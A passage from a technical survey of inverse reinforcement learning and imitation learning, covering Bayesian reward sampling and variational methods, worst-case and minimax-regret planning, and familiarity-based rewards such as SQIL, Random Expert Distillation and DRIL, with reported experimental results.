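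Choi and Kim also compared the two rules on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells. Given the correct Gaussian prior, the most probable reward lost less return than the mean in all four comparisons. The losses were 0.16 against 2.21 where the gap was clearest and 0.41 against 0.50 where it was smallest. By the theorem, an exactly computed mean would lose less on average if the assumptions held. The gap must therefore come from sampling error, from chance (each result averages only ten sets of demonstrations), or from the expert, which was optimal in the experiment but noisy in the model. Any of these can affect a real application too, and the most probable reward is much easier to compute.

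### Sampling rewards, and why it was slow

The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate its mean from samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through a grid of possible reward functions:

1. Start from a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random and compute the current policy's action values under it.
3. If some action now beats the one the policy chooses, update the policy until it is optimal for the new reward.
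4. Move to the new reward with a probability equal to its posterior probability divided by the current reward's, or 1 if that ratio is larger. Otherwise stay. Go back to step 2.

In the long run the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps this takes grows only with the square of the number of states N. The proof requires the largest reward to shrink like 1/N, which they consider harmless because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards. But if β stays the same, such small rewards describe an expert who barely distinguishes good actions from bad ones, so N demonstrated steps can hardly change the prior.

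The third step, updating the policy, takes the most computation. It is quick in a small grid, but with images as input, finding optimal action values means training a neural network for hours. Chan and van der Schaar note that a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times. Systems that apply inverse reinforcement learning at scale, such as those for route planning in Google Maps and for self-driving cars, have generally learned a single reward.

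One way round the problem is to ask people for different information. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use rankings of the demonstrations. The probability that someone prefers recording j to recording i is

exp(R_j/β) / (exp(R_i/β) + exp(R_j/β))

where R_i and R_j are the total rewards of the two recordings. Computing these totals requires no planning. With features learned in advance, the method drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop for Atari games, but it needs someone, or some automatic procedure, to rank the demonstrations.

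Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the original demonstrations and reversed the calculation. Going from a reward to its optimal action values requires planning, while going back takes one line:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[max_b Q(s′,b)]

Their algorithm, ValueWalk, therefore proposes action values and computes the reward from them. It uses the values for the likelihood and the reward for the prior, with a correction factor because equal steps in one space are unequal steps in the other. The calculation also has a gradient, which guides the walk towards probable values and allows longer steps. On small grids they measured the seconds each method needs for the equivalent of one independent sample:

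| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With 144 states, using gradients makes PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and ValueWalk, which walks through action values, is 24 times faster than that. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no difference between the two methods' samples. ValueWalk also handles continuous states, but it took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.

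### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. The designers choose a simple family of distributions q(r), usually Gaussian, and the learner searches it for the member closest to the posterior. This amounts to maximising

E_q[log P(demonstrations | r)] − KL(q, prior)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. The first term again requires optimal action values for every reward that q allows.

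Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), avoids this by training one action-value network Q for the whole distribution. Its objective has three terms:

Σ log π_Q(s,a) − KL(q, prior) + λ · Σ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

Here π_Q is the Boltzmann policy for Q, and s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. The first term alone is behavioural cloning. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training smaller language models from larger ones, points out that this term does not depend on the reward. Only the last term connects it to the reward, by making the reward that Q implies probable under q.

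AVRIL takes minutes to train. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to hospital records, where a learner cannot try out treatments. It predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods they tested, and the reward it learned for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell. They had no true reward to compare with the learned reward, and the accuracy scores measure agreement with doctors rather than patients' health.

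AVRIL does poorly when compared with a known true posterior. A single Q cannot represent uncertainty about the action values, so the distribution over rewards becomes too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues found that, in a grid of nine cells with λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five cells where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5 it was almost zero in eight cells, and with λ = 0.1 the distribution went back to the prior. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ.

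### QVIRL: a distribution over action values

QVIRL (Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning), developed by Bajgar and colleagues, combines the speed of variational methods with ValueWalk's reversed calculation. It fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the optimal action values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short vector. Action values correlate more strongly when their vectors are closer together. These correlations matter because demonstrations only reveal differences between action values, so all the values in a state can be uncertain together while the differences are known precisely.

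To compute the likelihood, QVIRL has to average the Boltzmann probabilities over this uncertainty. It uses an approximation:

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp(−(μ_a − μ_b) / √(β² + 3v/π²))

Here μ_a and μ_b are the mean values of actions a and b, v is the variance of the difference between their values, and π in this formula is the number 3.14. When v = 0, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula, and increasing v has the same effect as increasing β. If one of two actions is better by 1 on average and β = 0.5, the estimated probability that the expert takes it is 88% when v = 0 and 70% when v = 4.

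QVIRL computes rewards from action values with the same equation as ValueWalk, and that equation includes the largest action value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL therefore takes the actions two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, using a method Charles Clark published in 1961. For two independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has mean 0.56. A cruder version that uses only the action with the highest mean would give 0 and overestimate the reward one step earlier by about 0.5 when γ = 0.9. Bajgar and colleagues report that even this version usually works well.

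After this replacement, the reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian and its divergence from the prior has a closed form. Training minimises this divergence minus the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The posterior is trained only on states that appear in some data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding the learner's own runs, which need no expert, to cover states the expert never visited.

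### How good the posterior and its policies are

Tests of the method used 100 random 8-by-8 grids with a separate reward for each cell. The learner received five demonstrations of five steps each, which cover at most 25 of the 64 cells. Long ValueWalk runs supplied a reference posterior.

A calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward in 90% of cells. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90.1%, ValueWalk's in 88.8%, and AVRIL's in only 52.1%, although Bajgar and colleagues had given AVRIL the transition probabilities and tuned λ on separate grids. This tests the computation but not the prior, because the rewards were drawn from the learner's prior and the learner knew the expert's β. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also pass, so the returns are needed to show whether the posterior is useful.

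Bajgar and colleagues derived two policies from each posterior, one for the mean reward and one for the CVaR of the worst 10% of rewards. In the scores, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of the best policy, both under the true reward. Scores under other rewards can therefore exceed 100. The last two columns use the reference posterior:

| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of posterior |
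|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy comes within five points of ValueWalk's under the true reward. AVRIL's does worse than acting at random. In the worst tenth, AVRIL's CVaR policy scores about 100 points more than its mean policy, but still far less than ValueWalk's and QVIRL's policies. Optimising CVaR gains ValueWalk only about 2 points there and QVIRL about 1, and it lowers QVIRL's average return by 17 points. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre.

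The truly optimal policy scores only 64 on the posterior average and below zero in the worst tenth. It goes straight through cells that no demonstration covers, because their true rewards happen to be good. The posterior for those cells is wide and includes very negative rewards, so a learner with only the demonstrations to go on would need luck for this route to turn out well. ValueWalk's score is 25 points short mostly because it doesn't know the true rewards of those cells.

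For larger problems, Bajgar and colleagues trained on 20 demonstrations each of two Atari games, using only the screen images. They compared QVIRL with cloning, AVRIL and IQ-Learn, a method that learns a single action-value function from demonstrations:

| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

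A full posterior did not improve play. QVIRL roughly matched IQ-Learn in both Pong and Space Invaders, and cloning did about as well in Pong. QVIRL predicted held-out expert actions best, with a log-likelihood of −2.1 in Pong against −12.4 for IQ-Learn, but of the methods' log-likelihoods, only QVIRL's was calculated with a formula that allows for uncertainty. The learners played the same games as the expert, so these results cannot show whether a posterior helps in new environments. Training took 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

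The designers still have to supply β. In grids with few demonstrations, QVIRL did better when the designers assumed the expert was less careful than it really was. Underestimating the expert's care was generally safer than overestimating it.

A last experiment shows how a mean-reward policy handles a cell whose reward is uncertain. In a grid of nine cells, the learner knows every reward but one. Its prior for that reward has mean −1 and standard deviation 10, and one demonstration, which avoids the cell, leaves much of this uncertainty in place. The shortest way to the goal from a neighbouring corner leads through the unknown cell. Under the mean reward, going through is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2, so the learner goes through. If it instead subtracts two standard deviations from every reward, going through is worth 2.7 and it takes the longer way. The mean can be the same whether the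 learner is certain of the reward or not, so a planner that uses only the mean cannot account for uncertainty.

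## Planning for the worst reward that fits

An agent that averages over rewards accepts a small chance of disaster if the likely gain is large enough. It also needs a prior, which the demonstrations don't supply. Worst-case planning doesn't need probabilities over rewards, because it scores each policy under the reward in a given set that is least favourable to it. It then chooses the policy with the best score, so the result depends on the set and on what the score measures.

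### A game against an imaginary opponent

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), measure the learner against the expert. The learner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the reward under which that policy compares worst with the expert's. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the reward is w · φ(s), but here the weights must be zero or positive and sum to one, so the designers have to know whether more of each feature is good. The value of the game is

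v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the expert. The bracket is a weighted average of k differences, one per feature. An average is never below its smallest term, so the opponent puts all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proves in one line that v* is never negative. The learner can choose the expert's own policy, which earns exactly what the expert earns under every reward, so the best choice scores at least zero. The policy that attains v* therefore earns at least v* more than the expert under every reward in the class, including the true one.

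When v* is positive, the learner beats the expert on every feature. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used features that counted speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced this behavior, whereas the policy that solved the game drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. Solving the game without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero, gave the same behavior, so the improvement came from the designers' knowledge of the features, not the demonstrations.

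Designers who don't know whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative. A learner that exceeds the expert on one then falls short on the other, so v* is zero and the learner has to match the expert.

### Solving the game

Listing the learner's options is hopeless, since 100 states with five actions each allow about 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), considers only one policy per round:

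1. Give all k features the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights, and its feature expectations.
3. Shrink the weight of each feature on which this policy beats the expert, relative to those on which it falls behind.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds and return an equal mixture of the T policies.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the opponent moves first. So for any weights, some policy scores at least v*, and the policy in step 2 does so in every round. Freund and Schapire proved that weights updated in this way do nearly as well for the opponent, on average, as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The mixture therefore can't score much below v* even under those fixed weights. The number of rounds needed to get within ε of v* grows with ln k / (ε(1 − γ))². Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples this number, while Abbeel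 and Ng's bound grows more than a hundredfold.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Syed and Schapire estimate them where the expert went often and assume every other action leads to a dead state.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire replaced the rounds with a single linear program, LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning). It searches for an occupancy d and a number B:

maximise B, subject to B ≤ Σ d(s,a) · φᵢ(s,a) − μ_E,ᵢ for every feature i

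The occupancy must also satisfy the balance condition from the planning problem. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) / Σ_b d(s,b). On a 48 by 48 grid with one feature per cell, LPAL took 11 seconds to come within 5% of the expert's return, while the fastest version of MWAL took 19 minutes.

LPAL did worse in the driving simulator, where each expert was the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. No policy can beat such an expert on its best feature, so v* is zero and the expert's own policy solves the program, as do many better policies. With the true weights drawn at random, the fast expert's return averaged 8.25, LPAL's 8.84 and MWAL's 9.83. The worst-case objective rates all the tied policies equally, and Syed and colleagues describe LPAL's result as a failure to break ties well.

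### GAIL: an opponent with almost any reward

The guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider an opponent that may choose any reward function. This opponent can punish every difference between the learner's occupancy and the expert's without limit, so the learner must match the expert's occupancy exactly. With a finite set of recordings, the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from them.

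Their compromise is to charge the opponent for its choice of reward:

min over π of max over r of [Σ (d_E(s,a) − d(s,a)) · r(s,a) − ψ(r) − λH(π)]

Here ψ(r) is the penalty for choosing reward r, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. If ψ is zero for rewards in a chosen class and infinite for all others, this is the apprenticeship game with an entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a ψ that turns the opponent into a classifier. The classifier estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert, and the learner's reward is −log D(s,a). Training alternates between improving the classifier on new runs and improving the policy with a small step of reinforcement learning.

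A perfect classifier would give D = d/(d + d_E). The reward is then ln 2 (about 0.69) where the learner and expert act alike, and 0, the lowest possible value, for anything that only the learner does. The opponent's best score equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only if they are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, still presents GAIL in this form.

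Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needs about as much practice in the environment as training an expert from the true reward.

### Doing without the comparison

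All these methods compare the learner with the expert in the expert's environment. In the robot's second building there is no expert return to compare with. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, therefore maximise the return itself:

max over π of min over w in P of w · μ(π)

The set P contains the weights, each between −1 and 1, under which the expert's return is within ε of the best possible in the expert's own environment. The learner can then plan in any environment with the same features. With several experts, each in a different environment, P has more conditions.

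P has too many boundaries to list, but it is easy to check whether a candidate w is in P by computing the best policy for w in the expert's environment and comparing its return with the expert's. If the expert falls short by more than ε, w is not in P, and the comparison gives an inequality that w violates but every reward in P satisfies. Huang and colleagues prove that this check and an exact planner are enough to find the best worst-case policy in polynomial time.

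They also give a more practical algorithm. In each round, the learner plans for the sum of the opponent's past weights plus random noise, and the opponent picks the weights in P that are worst for the sum of the learner's past policies, also with noise. The learner's final policy is an equal mixture of its policies from all the rounds. The gap between the mixture's worst-case return and the best possible shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

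In one test, the expert crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain. The learner then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that contained a fifth kind, and it avoided the new terrain completely. No demonstration limits the new terrain's weight, so the opponent can set that weight to −1. A baseline that gave the new terrain a random reward sometimes crossed it.

A second test shows how adding an expert can change this. The task was to balance a pole on a cart, with a blue block on the left of the track and a yellow one on the right. The first expert had seen only the blue block and kept away from it. A learner given only this expert's policy avoided both blocks. When Huang and colleagues added an expert who had moved towards the yellow block, the learner extended its range to the right.

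### Treating a written reward as a demonstration

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward function that a designer wrote down after considering certain training environments. They treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, but only as far as the training environments test it. The designer is assumed to write a reward w̃ with probability proportional to

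exp(β · w* · φ̃)

where w* holds the true weights and φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment. A designer with a larger β is better at choosing rewards.

Computing the posterior for w* exactly would require planning for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation treats the problem as learning from demonstrations. The robot plans in the training environment with the written reward, then runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if it had received β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour.

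In the main experiment, the designer prepares a robot for a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map has 5% lava. Every weight for lava leads to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior. The robot draws samples from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava. A robot that simply follows the written reward may drive through the lava.

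Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each cell. The robot still largely avoided lava when the written reward was a linear function of these measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The robot can choose the worst sampled reward once for a whole route or separately at every step. Suppose one sample gives −10 for red floor and 0 for green, and another gives the reverse. A route that crosses one tile of each colour earns −10 under either sample, but the step-by-step rule scores it −20, which neither sample would produce. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be too pessimistic, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step rule more robust in their tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect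 that sampling is the reason, because the whole-route rule works well only if a single sample happens to give low reward to every dangerous kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to one candidate reward doesn't change which policy is best on average, but it can make that reward the worst one for every policy. For example, constant rewards fit any optimal expert, so the set may include a constant reward of −1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every policy then has a worst-case return of −1/(1 − γ), and the criterion cannot rank them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by measuring each route against the average features in training. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also lists comparison with baseline features as a way to plan cautiously.

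### Minimax regret

Another solution is to compare the learner with the best policy for each reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose whatever minimises the largest loss over the feasible set. For planning, the loss is the regret in the new environment:

min over π of max over feasible r of [best return under r − return of π under r]

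Adding a constant to r changes both returns equally in a task of fixed length, so the constant cancels out. The minimum also measures how uninformative the demonstrations are for the task. If the minimum is too large, the designers need more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how the three scores differ. An expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. The expert is imperfect, so both rewards are consistent with the choice:

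| Learner's policy | Worst return minus expert's | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| Bottom route | −10 | 90 | 10 |
| Top on one run in three | −6.7 | 83.3 | 6.7 |

A different row is best under each criterion. The apprenticeship game protects the learner from doing worse than the expert, maximising the worst return protects it from a low return, and minimising regret protects it from falling far short of the best return it could have achieved.

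Minimax regret is the hardest of the three to compute. In the first two problems, the opponent minimises a linear function of the reward, which is easy over a convex set. Regret includes the best return under r, which is the maximum of many linear functions, so regret is convex in r. The opponent has to maximise this convex function, whose largest value lies at a corner of the set, and a box of possible rewards for 100 states and five actions has 2⁵⁰⁰ corners. This difficulty disappears in the expert's own environment if the expert is optimal, because the expert then gets the best return under every feasible reward and copying the expert has no regret.

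Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the simpler problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that any feasible reward allows, then uses their midpoint as the estimate because it has the smallest worst-case error. In their example, six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the estimate was 0.20 and could be off by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by as much as 1.64. However, the midpoint still does not show which policy is better, because the range includes zero.

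### Where to cut off the set

The feasible set is unbounded, because multiplying a reward that fits an optimal expert by 1,000 gives another that fits. Any policy with some regret under one feasible reward therefore has unlimited worst-case regret. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli note that worst-case methods must restrict the set, usually by limiting every reward to between −1 and 1. They object that nobody knows what bias this choice introduces.

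The second building shows how much can depend on it. Suppose the robot knows every reward except the one for blue floor, b. The short route across one blue strip earns 7.1 + 0.9b, and the grey detour earns 3.1. For each range of b, the table gives the best policy under two of the criteria, where the robot may also choose at random:

| Allowed range of b | Highest worst-case return | Lowest worst-case regret |
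|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | blue route | blue route |
| −10 to 10 | detour | blue route on 72% of runs |
| −100 to 10 | detour | blue route on 13% of runs |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | detour | blue route on 50% of runs |

The demonstrations are the same in every row. With a narrow range, even the cautious robot crosses the blue floor, because the cut-off rules out any serious danger. With a very wide symmetric range, minimax regret amounts to tossing a coin, because the largest possible loss from crossing is nearly the same as the largest possible loss from staying away. The designers must choose the range using knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain. The range works much like a prior, except that it specifies only which rewards are possible, not how likely they are.

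A wide range of possible rewards can also make a robot avoid everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. This caution loses little if a familiar route is available and only slightly longer. But if the detour were closed and waiting at the junction earned nothing, a robot that maximises its worst-case return would wait forever once the range included rewards below −7.9, however unlikely they were. Methods such as BROIL (Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning) reduce this problem by giving bad cases extra weight without planning only for the worst one. Minimax regret reduces it by counting missed gains as losses. With b between −10 and 10, for example, the robot at the closed detour would cross the blue floor on 89% of runs.

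## A low fixed reward away from the demonstrations

Worst-case planning needs a range of possible rewards wherever the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain. A simpler rule assigns a high reward to steps that appear in the demonstrations and a single low reward, called the fallback reward, to everything else. The agent then plans as usual. Averaging over rewards can produce a similar rule, because the mean reward stays at the prior's mean wherever the demonstrations give no information.

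Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step the expert demonstrated and 0 for any other, with γ = 0.9. If it follows the expert's route and then waits at the dock, it earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If someone moves the robot k steps away from the route and it drives straight back, it earns nothing for k steps and 1 per step after that, so its return is 10γᵏ. That is 9 from one step away, 8.1 from two and 3.5 from ten. Because the return falls with distance, the best action is always the one that leads back fastest, whereas cloning does not guide the robot back.

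In the second building, suppose the robot recognises grey floor and the dock as familiar, but not blue floor. The grey detour earns 10, and the blue route earns 8.1 because the turn and the strip earn nothing. A detour of a hundred grey strips would also earn 10, as would circling on grey floor without reaching the dock, because every familiar step earns 1. The robot avoids blue floor only because it isn't in the recordings, whether or not it is dangerous. If the expert drove over a loose cable in every recording, driving over the cable would also earn 1.

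### SQIL: one for the expert's steps, zero for the agent's own

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, trained agents with exactly these two numbers. Their method, soft Q imitation learning, uses soft Q-learning, which estimates action values for an agent with an entropy bonus. With λ = 1, this agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

Training goes as follows:

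1. Store all demonstrated steps in memory with a reward of 1.
2. Let the agent act with its current policy, and store each of its own steps with a reward of 0.
3. Draw a batch that is half demonstrated steps and half the agent's own, and adjust Q to reduce (Q(s,a) − r − γV(s′))², where r is the stored reward and s′ the next state.
4. Go back to step 2.

The agent replays the demonstrations throughout training, so it can learn that their states are valuable before it has reached any of them. The reward depends on who took the step, so the agent gets 0 even when it imitates the expert perfectly. The average reward for acting like the expert therefore falls as the agent improves, though not below ½ if the demonstrations and the agent's own steps have equal weight in each batch. Reddy and colleagues stop training once the loss stops falling, and they report that the decline then does no harm.

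### How the two rewards follow from cloning

One can derive the rewards 1 and 0 from cloning. Under the soft policy, the log-probability of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), so cloning minimises the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the demonstrated steps. Cloning leaves Q unconstrained in all other states.

Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin proposed a remedy in 2014. As in ValueWalk, the action values imply a reward,

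R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

and one can penalise the size of R. The penalty acts as a sparsity prior, an assumption that most rewards are zero. Reddy and colleagues square R to make the penalty smooth, and replace the expected value with the value of the next state that actually occurred. With c and c′ as the weights of the penalties, the loss is

Σ [V(s) − Q(s,a) + cR(s,a)²] over demonstrated steps + Σ c′R(s,a)² over the agent's own steps

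To simplify the first sum, subtract γV(s′) from V(s) and add it back:

V(s) − Q(s,a) = [V(s) − γV(s′)] − R(s,a)

Each demonstrated step now contributes cR² − R, apart from the bracket. Completing the square gives

cR² − R = c(R − 1/(2c))² − 1/(4c)

The last term is constant, so the loss pulls the implied reward towards 1/(2c) on demonstrated steps and towards 0 on the agent's own steps. With c = ½, the targets are 1 and 0.

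The terms V(s) − γV(s′) remain. If γ = 1 and each demonstration ends in a state with value 0, their sum along a demonstration is the value of its starting state. SQIL drops this value, so it resembles cloning with a sparsity prior but is not identical to it. The penalty also explains why the agent learns to return to demonstrated states. R contains the value of the next state, so when the likelihood raises the values of demonstrated actions, the penalty raises the values of actions that lead to the states where those actions were taken.

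### Tests from unfamiliar starting positions

In a simulated car race, Reddy and colleagues rotated the car by 90 degrees at the start, so that it faced the edge of the road. None of the 20 demonstrations contained such a position. In a second game, Lunar Lander, the craft started somewhere the expert had never been. GAIL, the method with a classifier as its opponent, served as a comparison:

| Learner | Race, rotated start | Race, usual start | Landings, new start | Landings, usual start |
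|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −45 | 698 | 7% | 93% |
| GAIL | −97 | −66 | 67% | 93% |
| SQIL | 375 | 704 | 89% | 88% |
| Expert | 480 | 704 | 93% | 89% |

From the usual start, cloning did about as well as SQIL. From the rotated start, the cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass, while the SQIL agent made a tight turn through the grass, straightened out on the road and continued like the expert. The SQIL agent had practised from the rotated start during training, which cloning cannot do. The test therefore shows that two constant rewards are enough to learn a recovery by practice, but not that the agent could recover from a position it had never tried.

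On Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | New start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| Full SQIL | 89% | 88% |
| No steps of the agent's own | 12% | 87% |
| γ = 0, so Q ignores what follows | 41% | 84% |
| Own steps from random actions | 47% | 82% |
| With the starting-state term | 66% | 89% |

The agent needs information about what its actions lead to, and it must gather this with its own policy because random actions produce data from the wrong states. These needs are hardly noticeable when the agent begins from the usual start, where imitating the expert's actions is enough. The derivation from cloning includes a starting-state term, which makes the recovery worse.

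The weight on the agent's own steps was 1 in most tasks, but 0.01 in the race and one millionth on Lunar Lander, so a designer may have to tune it. Reddy and colleagues also did not prove that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy, even with unlimited demonstrations.

### Measuring how familiar a step is

SQIL does not check whether the agent's own steps resemble demonstrated ones. Other methods compute a familiarity score and use it as the reward. With camera images or continuous measurements, no state recurs exactly, so the score has to measure how similar a state is to the demonstrated ones, not just whether it matches one.

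Random Expert Distillation gets its score from two neural networks. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, give the first network, f, random weights and never change them. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce the outputs of f, but only on the expert's steps. The reward is

r(s,a) = exp(−σ · ‖f̂(s,a) − f(s,a)‖²)

The outputs nearly agree on steps like the expert's, so the reward there is close to 1. Elsewhere f̂ has not been trained, so the outputs usually differ and the reward drops towards 0. The designers choose σ so that most demonstrated steps score close to 1. An older kernel-based method provably finds the region the expert covered as the data grow, but Wang and colleagues concede that their networks lack this guarantee.

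They tested the reward in a driving simulator with obstacles, using one demonstration by a person. On a track 7,485 units long, their agent drove 4,825 units on average before a collision, compared with 1,033 for cloning and 795 for GAIL. The reward was near zero during collisions and just before them, although the learner had been given no information about obstacles. The reward measures only the difference from the demonstration, so these low values don't show that the learner recognized danger. Driving in an empty extra lane could have scored just as low, and clipping an obstacle would have scored high if the person had done it in the demonstration.

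On five simulated control tasks with four demonstrations each, the method matched or beat GAIL on most, but scored 3,072 against GAIL's 4,516 on a running task. On two of the tasks, it worked only when training started from a cloned policy. An agent that starts far from the expert's states gets almost no reward whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) addresses this by estimating the agent's own distribution as well as the expert's, which encourages exploration early in training. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) showed experimentally that the original method also performs worse when expert data are sparse.

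### Disagreement among cloned policies

A group of clones can provide the familiarity score instead. DRIL (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*) trains several cloned policies, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. They tend to agree where the data are dense and disagree where there are no data. The agent minimises the usual cloning loss plus the variance of these policies' probabilities for the actions it takes. In practice, DRIL turns the variance into a reward of +1 when it is within the normal range for demonstrated steps and −1 when it is higher.

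They also bound how much the agent can lose. Pick any set U of states. Let α be the largest factor by which any policy the learner could choose visits a state in U more often than the expert does. Let β be the smallest variance among the clones for any action in any state outside U. Let κ be the smallest value of α/β over all choices of U. The proof has three steps:

- Inside U, the agent's disagreement with the expert is at most α times its cloning loss. Outside U, each visit can add at most 1 to the disagreement but costs at least β in variance. Total disagreement is therefore at most κ times the training loss.
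- The expert's own policy would have a training loss of at most 2ε, where ε is the accuracy of the optimisation. The agent gets within ε of the best, so its training loss is at most 3ε.
- As in DAgger's guarantee, each disagreement costs at most u, the largest loss from a single wrong action. Over T steps, the loss is at most 3uκεT.

In a three-state problem where cloning loses T²ε, κ is about 12. No policy can visit the expert's two states more often than the expert does, so α is at most 1 there. The clones have no data in the third state, so their action probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. The bound is then 36uεT, which is smaller than T²ε for tasks longer than 36u steps. In 500 simulated trials, the agent's loss stayed low even with one demonstration, while cloning sometimes lost a lot.

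The bound depends on the clones disagreeing about every action in every reachable state that the expert never visits. If they all agree on one action in one such state, κ is infinite, because including the state in U makes α infinite and leaving it out makes β zero. Networks with the same architecture and nearly the same training data could well agree by accident.

DRIL needs the cloning loss as well as the variance, because the cloning loss trains the policy to match how often the expert takes each action. Brantley and colleagues give an example in which the expert takes a wrong action 10% of the time in one state. Random Expert Distillation treats both the right and wrong actions as familiar in that state, so a policy that always takes the wrong one incurs no penalty.

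### A reward that fades to zero

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, compute a reward directly from one cloned policy q:

r(s,a) = α · [log q(a|s) − log p(a|s)]

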